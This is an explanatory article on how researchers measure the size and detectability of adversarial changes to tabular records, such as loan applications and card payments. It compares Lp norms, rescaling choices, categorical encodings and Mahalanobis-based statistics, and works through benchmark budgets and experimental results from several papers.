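# Measuring the cost and visibility of adversarial changes to tabular data

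## What is an adversarial change to a table, and who might notice it?

An adversarial change to a table is an edit to one of its rows, made so that a machine-learning model will misjudge that row. The row may be a loan application or a card payment, and the model helps decide whether to accept it. Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of robustness tests for fraud and credit models. Because only a tiny share of payments are fraudulent, reviewing every payment by hand is uneconomical. Models do nearly all of the screening, so fraudsters have good reason to study them. To measure a model's robustness, researchers have to say how large a change it can withstand, but they disagree about what "large" means when one column holds dollars, another holds hours and a third holds the name of a degree.

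### Records and scores

A tabular record is one row of a table. The columns, or features, differ in meaning, unit and type. A numeric feature is a quantity, such as income. An ordinal feature has an order but no fixed distance between its steps, such as a loan grade from A to G. A categorical feature has no order, such as the purpose of a loan. Images are much more uniform. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) points out that every number in a typical image is the colour of a pixel, whereas a table may put a salary next to an age and a marital status.

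Real tables are also lopsided. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a platform that matched borrowers with individual lenders. Borrowers' annual income averages about $74,000, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about $62,000 and a maximum of $8.7 million. The interest rate averages 13.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.5.

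Most models accept only numbers, so other values have to be converted. Niewzwaag's team numbered the lender's fine-grained grades, A1 to G5, from 1 to 35. The same method would be wrong for a loan's purpose, because numbering "car", "house" and "medical" as 1, 2 and 3 would place "house" halfway between the other two. The usual remedy is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a one in the column that applies and zeros in the others, so "house" becomes (0, 1, 0). But an attack that changes numbers by small amounts can leave 0.6 in one column and 0.4 in another. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the result is a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

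Researchers usually rescale numeric columns as well. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled each one so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. *FraudBench* subtracted the column's average from each value and divided the result by the column's standard deviation.

The model is a classifier. In the notation of Kireev and colleagues, it computes a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1 for a record $x$, then outputs 1 if $f(x) > 1/2$ and 0 otherwise. In fraud detection, the score is usually an estimate of the probability that a payment is fraudulent. A payment that scores above 1/2 is blocked, so an attacker whose payment scores 0.51 needs to lower the score only slightly, say to 0.49, to get it through.

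### How an evasion attack works

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes what goes into it. (Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, poisoning.) The attacker starts from a record that the classifier would reject and changes some of its features, staying within what the domain allows: a payment can be larger or smaller, but it can't be negative. If the classifier now accepts the record, the attack has worked. The changed record is an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation, $\delta$. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, write this as

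$$x^{adv} = x + \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^{adv}) \neq y,$$

where $f$ here stands for the classifier's decision and $y$ is the record's correct class. They add in words that $x^{adv}$ should be similar to $x$. Most of the disagreement in this field is about that word "similar".

How the attacker finds a good $\delta$ depends on access. *TabAttackBench* (2025) explains that a white-box attacker can compute exact gradients because they know the model's architecture, parameters and training data. The gradient gives, for each feature, the direction in which a small change would most increase the model's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the best-known method of this kind, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every feature by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of that feature's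 entry in the gradient.

A black-box attacker can only submit records and see the model's outputs, while a grey-box attacker also knows part of the model's internals. Black-box attacks are more common in the real world, according to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review. But He and colleagues observe that most existing methods assume a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model.

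The mismatch matters less than it might seem, because an attacker who can query a model can train a substitute on its outputs, attack the substitute with full access, and then submit the result to the original model. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use this argument in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to defend their white-box assumption. The mismatch is a bigger problem for gradient-boosted decision trees, a very common type of fraud model, because they have no gradient to follow even when the attacker has full access. For these models, *FraudBench* uses attacks that need only the model's outputs.

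### Norms and budgets

The standard way to state the size of a perturbation is an $L_p$ norm. For a perturbation with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ it is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Different values of $p$ reward different habits in an attacker. Take a perturbation of three features, (3, −4, 0):

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (3, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
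| $L_0$ | number of entries that changed | 2 |
| $L_1$ | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 7 |
| $L_2$ | straight-line length | 5 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest single change | 4 |

($L_0$ is not strictly a norm, since the formula breaks down at $p = 0$; $L_\infty$ is the formula's limit as $p$ grows.) An attacker who must keep $L_0$ small will change few features, possibly by a lot. With a limit on $L_\infty$, the attacker can change every feature as long as no single change is too big.

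That limit is the budget, $\varepsilon$. A bounded attack searches for the most damaging perturbation with $\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon$, while an unbounded attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The budget need not be a distance. Kireev's team use $\varepsilon$ for the most an attacker will spend.

A value of $\varepsilon$ means little unless we know how the columns were scaled. The Lending Club study and *FraudBench* both set $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the $L_\infty$ norm, but they rescale the data differently, so 0.1 is a tenth of a column's range in the first and a tenth of its standard deviation in the second. For a column with a few very large values, such as income, those can be very different sums of money. Rescaling also does not settle whether a step in one column is comparable to a step of the same size in another, which is the main reason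 to doubt these norms on tables.

### Where the demand for imperceptibility came from

The idea of an adversarial change came from work on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change, measured in $L_2$, that would make the network give that label. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled every altered image an ostrich. The altered images look the same as the originals, and the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065.

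They expected a network to ignore such changes because a tiny change to a picture does not alter what the picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues made this idea more precise. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a sensible classifier should not react to differences smaller than that. In their best-known demonstration, $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest of the eight bits.

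In image work, a small $\varepsilon$ hid the change from anyone looking and more or less guaranteed that the correct answer stayed the same. In a table, a change can be hard to notice and still alter the correct answer. If an applicant really earns $10,000 more, her credit risk is different, and a model that changes its answer may be right to do so. If she only writes down $10,000 more, her ability to repay hasn't changed. The record is identical in both cases, so no measure of distance between records can distinguish them. Kireev and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that the correct class stay the same, and count a changed record as a threat if it is possible, affordable and gets through.

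Carlini and Wagner treated $L_p$ norms as reasonable approximations of what people perceive in images, but said that none is perfect and that other domains need other measures.

### Who is looking?

Whether a change is imperceptible depends on the observer. Papers about images hardly mention the observer because it is so obvious, but with tables, any of four observers might examine a changed record, or several of them might do so in turn.

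The first person who might notice is an expert who reads the record. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) imagine a bank customer who expects a refusal and fills in false information to get the loan. They argue that the attack succeeds only if the application still looks credible to an expert. They also think tables are harder to read than pictures, because nearly anyone can tell what a photograph shows and whether it looks doctored, while judging a loan file takes training. Another group, He and colleagues, seems to say the opposite. They applied the fast gradient sign method to a photograph of a sleeping koala and to a medical record from a diabetes dataset, and reported that people can easily see the difference in the record but not in the photograph.

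Both claims can be true because the two observers see different information. The reader He describes can compare the original record with the altered one. A loan officer sees only the form the applicant sent in, and a stated income of $60,000 does not look odd merely because the honest figure was $50,000. The officer can, however, check some fields against documents. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), a study of fraud detection, accordingly ties imperceptibility to the fields that human operators check most often. It also gives a practical definition, under which an attack is imperceptible if it passes the fraud check and nobody remarks on it.

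A program may also notice the change. A validity check rejects impossible records before the model scores them, such as those with a negative amount or a monthly instalment that does not follow from the loan's size, rate and term. An outlier check looks for values that are possible but unusual. Zeng and colleagues tested a crude version of the outlier check as a defence, in which any number more than three standard deviations from its column's average was moved back to that limit. They measured the model's PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it ranks bad cases above good ones. On Lending Club data, against an attacker who produced only valid records, PR-AUC was 0.105 both with and without the check. On a set of online payments, it was slightly worse with the check (0.367) than without it (0.412). These results are only weak evidence against outlier checks in general, because the attacker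 could change each feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, which will rarely move an ordinary value anywhere near the limit.

Sometimes the observer who matters is the victim. A phishing page, which might imitate a bank's website to collect passwords, has to get past an automatic detector and then fool a human visitor. Changes that help it evade the detector may make the visitor more likely to recognise it. In the user studies behind *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), participants recognised 51 percent of ordinary phishing pages and 62 percent of adversarial ones, though more than a third of the adversarial pages still fooled them. They did about equally well on legitimate pages in both studies (86 and 88 percent), so a general difference in alertness is unlikely to explain why they caught more of the adversarial pages.

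Often nobody inspects the data, which is normal for card payments. Kireev and colleagues describe a toy fraud detector that sees only the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. There is no obvious answer to whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, and an attacker who can raise the amount from $200 to $2,000 without being flagged will not care. Kireev and colleagues conclude that imperceptibility can be irrelevant to tables, which is nearly the opposite of what Ballet and colleagues claim. Their approach still allows for an observer, since an attacker who might get caught can subtract the expected loss from the expected gain.

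### One loan application, three changes

An invented loan application makes it easier to compare the rival measures of size. A bank's classifier refuses the application, and the applicant considers three ways to alter it. Change A raises the stated income by $10,000. Change B moves the time of the application from 10:00 to 15:00. Change C replaces the education category with a different one. Suppose each change alone would turn the refusal into an approval, so that all three are equally successful and we need to compare only their size.

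| Change | Feature | Alteration | Range of the feature | Standard deviation | Correlation with repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Income | +$10,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 | 0.30 |
| B | Hour of application | +5 hours | 23 hours | 3 hours | 0.05 |
| C | Education | one category to another | none | none | none |

The range is the gap between the highest and lowest values in the bank's data; hours run from 0 to 23. The correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line. In this bank's data, higher earners repay somewhat more often, and the hour at which people apply is almost unrelated to repayment. The income column has less extreme values than the real one from Lending Club, which includes a borrower with an income of $8.7 million. Education has no entries in the last three columns because a category has no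 range, standard deviation or correlation until someone chooses how to convert it to numbers.

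## Why does an ordinary distance say so little about a changed record?

The formula for an $L_p$ norm uses only the numbers in a record, not what a column measures, who filled it in or how hard the value was to change. The measured sizes of the three changes to the loan application therefore depend heavily on how the bank stores its data.

### Units

Suppose the bank stores income in dollars, the hour as a number from 0 to 23, and education as a one-hot vector. Change A has an $L_2$ size of 10,000 and change B has a size of 5, so by this measure the change to income is 2,000 times as large as the change to the hour. Change C turns a one into a zero and a zero into a one, so its size is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$.

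That ratio comes entirely from the units, and it would change with them even if the applicant did the same thing. If the bank stored income in thousands of dollars, A would shrink to 10. If it kept income in dollars but stored times in seconds, B would grow to 18,000 and exceed A.

Changes to the column with the largest numbers also mask changes to the others. A and B together have a size of $\sqrt{10{,}000^2 + 5^2}$, or about 10,000.001, so an applicant who has already altered her income can alter the hour while barely increasing the distance.

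### Rescaling

Rescaling removes the units. Min-max scaling, which Niewzwaag's team used, divides a change by the column's range. A becomes 10,000/500,000 = 0.02 and B becomes 5/23 = 0.217. One-hot columns already run from 0 to 1, so C stays at 1.41. This reverses the order of the three changes, with income going from the largest to the smallest.

A single extreme value can distort the new numbers too. Suppose the bank's incomes run from zero to $500,000, and then it adds a borrower who earns $8.7 million, like the one in the Lending Club data. The range is now $8.7 million, and A shrinks to about 0.001.

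| Change | Raw $L_2$ size | After min-max scaling | After one income of $8.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: income +$10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| B: hour +5 | 5 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| C: education swap | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 used to allow our applicant to overstate her income by $50,000. It now allows $870,000, although neither she nor her application has changed. The bank could cap extreme incomes before rescaling, but then the size of A would depend on where it put the cap.

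Rescaling sets how much a change in one column counts relative to a change in another. Min-max scaling treats the whole range of incomes as equal to the whole range of hours, so a difference of one hour counts as much as a difference of about $21,700 in income, or $378,000 once the millionaire is in the data. Neither figure has anything to do with lending. Dividing by the standard deviation makes one outlier matter less, but the relative weights still come from the spread of the data.

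### Categories

Under one-hot encoding, changing one category to another always has an $L_\infty$ size of 1 and an $L_2$ size of 1.41, whatever the categories mean. A change from a master's degree to a doctorate is as large as a change from no schooling to a doctorate.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that attacks designed to keep $L_2$ small tend to leave categories alone, because swapping one category for another adds a large, fixed distance, while changing a numeric column can fool the same model at a much smaller one. They do this even if a real applicant would find it easier to tick a different box than to invent a payslip.

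An $L_\infty$ budget can't allow plausible category swaps while blocking absurd ones. A budget of 0.3 forbids every swap, and a budget of 1 allows every swap, in all the categorical columns at once. The smaller budget does allow fractional categories, such as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

Attacks without further restrictions can produce much less realistic values. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), a black-box attack called HopSkipJump wrote values as high as 247,739 into the one-hot columns for the State feature, where only zeros and ones make sense. A constrained version of the attack produced valid categories.

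Another solution is to keep the categories fixed. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) does this with Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Of the model's 102 inputs, 96 are one-hot columns, and the attack can change only the other six. A record can still become inconsistent, because the dataset stores education as both a category and a number, and the attack can change the number but not the category. The paper therefore presents its results as a test of the continuous features only.

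Numbering the categories avoids the fixed distance but brings back the invented order. Suppose the bank numbers its education categories alphabetically: bachelor's degree 1, doctorate 2, high school 3, master's degree 4. The distance from high school to a doctorate is then 1, while the distance from a bachelor's degree to a master's is 3, the largest of any pair.

### Direction and starting point

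A norm also assigns the same size to a change and its reverse. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists this symmetry, $\|x-y\| = \|y-x\|$, among the axioms that a distance should satisfy. The axiom is reasonable for geometry, but it ignores the motives of people who want to deceive a classifier. An applicant has a motive to overstate her income and almost never one to understate it, yet both lies have a size of 0.02.

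Sometimes an attacker can change a value in only one direction. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses a dataset of network traffic in which the attacker runs a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and can't reduce the number of connections. The norm treats an increase and an equal decrease as the same distance, so the researchers have to rule out decreases with a separate constraint. Kireev and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the distance with a cost that can differ between an increase and a decrease.

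A norm doesn't depend on the starting value, because the formula uses only the perturbation. Raising a stated income from $20,000 to $30,000 has the same norm as raising it from $400,000 to $410,000, although the first is a 50 percent increase and the second is a 2.5 percent increase.

An ordinary distance is even less reliable for clock times, because they restart at midnight. If the applicant in change B had started at 22:00 and waited the same five hours, the record would go from 22 to 3, a difference of 19. After scaling, that is 0.826, nearly four times the size of change B.

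### Many small changes

Many attacks on tables give each feature its own limit and check the limits separately. An $L_\infty$ budget also checks each feature separately, but applies the same limit to all of them, so once one feature has moved by the full limit, nine more can move as far without increasing the distance. An applicant who needs a forged document for each field would need ten forgeries to make those ten changes. Kireev and colleagues object to separate limits because they consider it realistic to assume that changing more features costs the attacker more.

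Other norms do grow with the number of changes. Ten changes of 0.1 have an $L_1$ size of 1, ten times that of a single change, and an $L_2$ size of about 0.32. But under $L_2$, a small change adds very little to a much larger one. After min-max scaling, A alone has a size of 0.02, B alone has a size of 0.217, and the two together have a size of 0.218. Once the applicant has changed the hour, her false income adds less than 0.001.

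The $L_1$ distance doesn't shrink when the same total change is spread over more columns, so it is the best of the usual norms on this point. But it still adds dollars to hours, with relative weights that depend on how the columns happened to be scaled.

### The evidence from images

All of these problems come from the mixed columns of a table, but Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that norms don't work well for images either. They separated the claim that a small norm is necessary for similarity, meaning that any two images that look alike must be within the budget, from the claim that it is sufficient, meaning that any two images within the budget must look alike.

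Earlier work had undermined the first claim by slightly rotating and shifting pictures. A person still sees the same dog in one rotated picture, but a network labels it a cat. Yet in the two examples that Sharif's team reproduce, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers in the image changed, and the $L_2$ distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43.

Three online studies with 399 participants in total (the published abstract gives 299) tested the second claim. Each participant labelled 25 images from one of three groups: unaltered, altered to fool only the network, or altered to fool people as well. The two altered groups were about equally far from the originals.

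| Norm and images | Distance from the original | Correct labels, unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, handwritten digits | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $L_2$, small photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$, small photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clearest for the digits. A member of the team edited 75 of them by hand to look like other digits, changing as few pixels as possible. People then misread almost all of them, and were about as confident as the people who had seen the originals.

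This means that the budget alone didn't rule out visible changes to the adversarial images in earlier papers, not that those images were visibly altered. Sharif and colleagues accept that a smaller budget might guarantee similarity, though it might also prevent attacks from working. Their test is also indirect, since someone can notice that an image has been tampered with and still label it correctly.

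Ballet and colleagues cite this study, but argue that norms suffer less from these flaws on tables because tables can't be manipulated the way pictures can. They are right about rotations and shifts, which have no equivalent for a loan application. But norms fail in a similar way when the application moves from 22:00 to 03:00, because they assign a large distance to a modest change.

The edited digits have a counterpart in tabular data. If an applicant changes only a yes-or-no field for past defaults, $L_0$ is 1, the smallest possible change, but her record now describes a very different borrower. Ballet's experiments also avoided the hardest cases, since they dropped unordered categories and treated discrete features as continuous. So I think their reply only weakly supports plain norms, and they go on to use a weighted norm.

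### Why researchers still use norms

Norms are easy to enforce. If a gradient step pushes the perturbation over the budget, an $L_2$ attack scales it back to the limit by multiplying it by $\varepsilon / \|\delta\|_2$, and an $L_\infty$ attack clips each entry to $\pm\varepsilon$. Either correction takes a line of code and works on any table. To measure changes in dollars, someone must first set a price for changing each column.

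A shared norm also makes results easier to compare. *TabularBench* (2024), by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, ranks models on a public leaderboard built from more than 200 evaluations, on data ranging from loans to malware. Every model faces the same attack with the same budget. If a different expert decided what counts as a large change in each dataset, disagreements about those decisions could distract from comparing the models.

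They defend $L_2$ mainly by arguing that the alternatives were no better supported. Several researchers had proposed measures of imperceptibility for tables, but nobody had tested them against human judgement or compared them with one another, so there was no clear reason to pick one. That is a fair reason to use a familiar norm as a placeholder, but it doesn't show that the norm measures anything an attacker or a loan officer cares about.

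### What the benchmark budgets allow

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) first runs a fast gradient attack, then a slower genetic search on the records where the gradient attack failed. A changed record counts as a success only if it makes the model misclassify it, satisfies the dataset's rules and lies within an $L_2$ distance of 0.5 from the original. Simonetto and colleagues use this limit for all four of their datasets, and chose $L_2$ because they consider it suitable for both numerical and categorical features. TabularBench uses the same attack and distance limit. Its example code min-max scales the numerical features and one-hot encodes the categorical ones.

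If the attack measures distance in that encoding, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker who changes only one numeric column move it by half its range. At our invented bank, that is $250,000 of income, 25 times change A. But swapping one category for another is a distance of 1.41, so the attacker can't change any categories.

Lending Club's loans run for either 36 or 60 months. Switching between them moves the record a distance of 1.41 if the term is a category, and 1 if it is a number rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Both are over the budget, so a borrower could not ask for a shorter loan. But the same budget would let a borrower raise their stated income by half its range, which is more than $4 million a year if incomes in the benchmark's data reach the $8.7 million found in Niewzwaag's copy.

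At the invented bank, this budget and the two $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 from Niewzwaag's team and Zeng's team permit very different changes:

| Budget | Most that income can change | Most that the hour can change | Changes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ of 0.5, min-max scaling (Simonetto and colleagues) | $250,000 | 11.5 hours | A and B |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.1, min-max scaling (Niewzwaag and colleagues) | $50,000 | 2.3 hours | A |
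| $L_\infty$ of 0.1, standard deviations (Zeng and colleagues) | $2,000 | 18 minutes | none |

Each figure in the first row assumes that the attacker changes nothing else. If education is one-hot encoded, none of the budgets allows change C. Two papers can therefore both report robustness at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ even though their limits for the same column differ by a factor of 25.

Even within one benchmark, the effect of a distance budget of 0.5 depends on the number of features. The loan data have 28 features and the botnet data have 756. If all the features were numeric, an attacker who spread the budget evenly could move each one by about 9 percent of its range in the loan data, but by less than 2 percent in the botnet data.

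The budget also has a large effect on the results. Simonetto and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of records that a model still classifies correctly under attack. On a dataset of phishing links, the TabTransformer model scored 31.5 percent with a budget of 0.25, 8.9 percent with 0.5, and 0.6 percent with 1. On the botnet data, a different model stayed at 95.3 percent even with a budget of 5. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which applies CAA to large pretrained models for tables, also found that the budget drastically affects robustness.

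Raising the distance budget from 1 to 5 changes the kind of attack as well as its size. In the example code's encoding, swapping one one-hot category for another moves a record by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$, so a budget of 1 allows no swaps. A budget of 5 allows up to twelve at once, since $\sqrt{2 \times 12} \approx 4.9$.

Larger budgets can also make an attack's results less reliable. On the loan data, the robust accuracy of one model fell from 53.6 percent at a budget of 0.5 to 38.5 percent at 1, then rose to 48.9 percent at 5. A larger budget allows every changed record that a smaller one does, so the model can't have become more robust, and the attack must have missed some records that would have fooled it.

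A defence can work well at one budget and fail at another. On the phishing data, Simonetto and colleagues trained a model called TabNet on adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy was 91.8 percent at a budget of 0.5 but zero at a budget of 5, where a version also trained on synthetic data stayed above 40 percent. To know which result matters, a bank or an email provider has to know how large a change its attackers can make. Kireev and colleagues make the same point about $L_p$ budgets in general, arguing that deciding how large a perturbation is acceptable takes knowledge of the domain.

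## Can statistics tell whether a changed record looks normal?

An $L_p$ norm measures only how far a changed record is from the original. He et al. also compare the changed record with the rest of the table, on the theory that a change is harder to spot if the result looks like ordinary data. They list seven properties that an imperceptible change should have. A program can compute the first four, but judging the other three requires knowing what the columns mean.

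| Property | What it asks of a changed record | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | It is close to the original | $L_1$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ norm |
| Sparsity | Few features differ from the original | $L_0$ |
| Deviation | It fits the spread and correlations of the data | Mahalanobis distance |
| Sensitivity | Features that rarely vary have barely moved | changes divided by standard deviations |
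| Immutability | Fixed facts, such as date of birth, are the same | judgement |
| Feasibility | Every value is realistic, so nobody is 200 years old | judgement |
| Feature interdependency | Related fields agree, such as age and age group | judgement |

Proximity is the norm of the perturbation, $\|x^{adv} - x\|_p$, and sparsity is the number of features it changes ($L_0$). Sensitivity and deviation also use the other rows of the table.

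### Sensitivity

Sensitivity divides the change in each numeric feature by that feature's standard deviation, then adds up the results:

$$SEN(x, x^{adv}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|x_i^{adv} - x_i|}{SDV(x_i)}.$$

In the loan application, change A has a sensitivity of 10,000/20,000 = 0.5 and change B has a sensitivity of 5/3 = 1.67. Sensitivity is meant to reflect that even a small change stands out in a column where most values are close together. But the formula measures only how far a value moved, not where it ended up, so change B scores more than three times as high as change A even though 15:00 is an ordinary time to apply for a loan.

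Change C has no sensitivity because the formula leaves out categories. The applicant can therefore claim any degree without affecting this measure.

### Deviation

The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account as well as spread:

$$MD(x^{adv}, x) = \sqrt{(x^{adv} - x)\,V^{-1}\,(x^{adv} - x)^T}.$$

Here $V$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. If no features are correlated, the formula divides each feature's change by that feature's standard deviation and takes the $L_2$ length of the result.

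Suppose the bank also asks for the applicant's monthly rent, which has a correlation of 0.8 with income. If we measure both in standard deviations, a change of $a$ in income and $b$ in rent has a Mahalanobis distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2 + b^2 - 1.6ab}{0.36}}.$$

Change A raises income by half a standard deviation, so its distance is $\sqrt{0.25/0.36} = 0.83$. If the applicant also raises her stated rent by 0.4 standard deviations, the distance falls to $\sqrt{0.09/0.36} = 0.5$. People who earn more usually pay more rent, so the higher rent makes the higher income more believable. If she lowers her stated rent by 0.4 standard deviations instead, the distance rises to 1.42.

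| Measure | False income only | False income and false rent |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity ($L_0$) | 1 | 2 |
| Proximity ($L_2$, in standard deviations) | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Deviation (Mahalanobis) | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The second lie makes the change more visible by three of the measures and less visible by the fourth. He and colleagues want attacks to alter as few features as possible, but they also warn that changing income without changing related features could produce an easily detected anomaly. They don't say which matters more, and it probably depends on who checks the record. A loan officer who asks for documents has two lies to catch instead of one, while a program that searches for odd combinations is less likely to flag the record.

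The Mahalanobis distance can also measure the size of change C. The one-hot columns for education always add up to 1, so the covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse, and we have to drop a column or use a substitute for the inverse. If we ignore correlations with other features, the distance between two categories with shares $p$ and $q$ of the data is then $\sqrt{1/p + 1/q}$. Suppose 40 percent of applicants finished only high school, 30 percent have a bachelor's degree and 2 percent have a doctorate. The distance from high school to a bachelor's degree is then 2.4, and to a doctorate it is 7.2. These distances are more informative than a fixed 1.41 for every swap, though they can make a change look suspicious only because the new degree is rare.

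### Distance from the original or from the centre

To find outliers, statisticians usually measure a record's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the data. He et al. measure it from the original record instead, so their deviation shows how far the record moved, adjusted for correlations, but not whether the changed record is unusual.

An applicant's income is one standard deviation below average and her rent is one standard deviation above. Her honest record is $\sqrt{10} = 3.16$ from the centre. If the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, 95 percent of records lie within 2.45 of the centre, so a standard outlier test flags her. If she then overstates her income by half a standard deviation, her distance from the centre falls to 2.39 and she passes. Her deviation, as He and colleagues define it, is 0.83, the same as for anyone else who overstates their income by that amount.

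### The experiment

He et al. tested five attacks on three models: logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and a small neural network. The five datasets were Adult, German Credit, COMPAS (used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend), Diabetes and Breast Cancer. They one-hot encoded the categorical features.

Two of the attacks had an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps instead of one. The other three had no budget and searched for a small $L_2$ change. DeepFool treats the boundary between the classes as if it were flat and steps just across it, repeating this until the prediction changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a combination of distance and the model's confidence in the right answer. LowProFool uses Ballet's weighted norm and ran only on the two datasets without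 categorical features.

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool succeeded on 73 to 98 percent of records. Carlini–Wagner succeeded on 45 to 91 percent of records against logistic regression and the neural network, but on 5 to 26 percent against the support vector classifier. The researchers excluded Carlini–Wagner against the support vector classifier from the rest of the analysis because its success rate fell below their 30 percent threshold.

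In all fifteen combinations of model and dataset, DeepFool's success rate is within three percentage points of the model's accuracy before the attack. The formula counts a success whenever the prediction for the changed record differs from the true class. With two classes, an attack that reversed every prediction would also correct the model's original errors, so its success rate would equal the original accuracy. DeepFool probably came close to reversing every prediction. A success rate of 80 percent may therefore reflect the model's accuracy more than any weakness in the attack.

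The attacks mainly changed numeric features. They changed an average of 7.4 to 8 of the eight features in Diabetes and nearly all 30 in Breast Cancer. On the three mixed datasets, they rarely changed categorical features. FGSM and PGD couldn't switch categories because their budget limited each change to 0.3, which is too small to turn a zero into a one. DeepFool has no such limit and sometimes changed categories, including race and sex.

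### Is there a trade-off?

He and colleagues conclude that attacks on tables have to trade success against imperceptibility. The results for the neural network on Adult fit this well:

| Attack | Success | Features changed | $L_2$ distance | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.7% | 3.69 | 0.57 | 0.078 | 2.50 |
| PGD | 85.2% | 3.69 | 0.57 | 0.079 | 2.50 |
| DeepFool | 84.5% | 4.74 | 0.96 | 0.286 | 2.67 |
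| Carlini–Wagner | 45.2% | 3.09 | 0.19 | 0.028 | 0.49 |

Carlini–Wagner made the smallest changes by every measure, but it fooled the model about half as often as the others.

(The deviation figures are useful only for comparing attacks with each other. A Mahalanobis distance can't be smaller than the largest single change in standard deviations. If the columns ran from 0 to 1, as they did in the team's later benchmark, a change of 0.3 would be at least 0.6 standard deviations, so a deviation of 0.078 must be on a different scale from the formula.)

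The support vector classifier is an exception to the trade-off between success and imperceptibility. On Adult, DeepFool fooled it slightly more often than FGSM (85.3 percent against 84.8), with about a fifth of the $L_2$ distance (0.11 against 0.57) and about a ninth of the deviation. Both attacks changed the same number of features. DeepFool was the most successful attack on this model. Excluding Carlini–Wagner, no other attack was less perceptible by any measure. So the size of the trade-off depends on the model, and a better search sometimes eliminates it.

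The researchers also compared successful and unsuccessful records within each attack. For the attacks without a budget, the successful records had usually moved further. But when an attack reversed nearly every prediction, many of its "failures" were records that the model had originally misclassified. Models tend to make mistakes near the boundary between classes, where a small change is enough to reverse the prediction. Some of the gap may therefore come from how close the records started to the boundary, rather than from success requiring a larger change.

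### Records that fail a common-sense check

Averages can hide absurd individual records. In one COMPAS record, DeepFool changed an 80-year-old with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38, but left the age category at "Greater than 45". In another record it changed both the age and the category correctly, which He and colleagues attribute to coincidence because nothing in the algorithm links the two columns.

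In a Diabetes record, DeepFool raised a patient's body mass index from 29.7 to 59.85 and cut their insulin from 45 to 13.43, below the expected range of 16 to 166. Carlini–Wagner made smaller changes to the same record but still raised the body mass index to 45.97, which means severe obesity.

Like the loan officer, a nurse who saw only the new record might accept the Carlini–Wagner version, because some patients have a body mass index of 46. A false value can still be possible, so He's feasibility check, which identifies impossible values, can miss it.

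### TabAttackBench and its ranking

*TabAttackBench*, which He built with a partly different team, applies the four numerical measures on a larger scale, covering five attacks, random noise, four models, and eleven datasets. It drops LowProFool and adds the basic iterative method (BIM), which is similar to PGD but starts from the original record instead of a random point nearby.

For deviation, it reports an outlier rate, the share of changed records whose Mahalanobis distance is above the threshold $t = \sqrt{\chi^2_{\alpha,d}}$. Here $\chi^2_{\alpha,d}$ is the critical value of the chi-squared distribution for the chosen significance level $\alpha$ and the number of features $d$.

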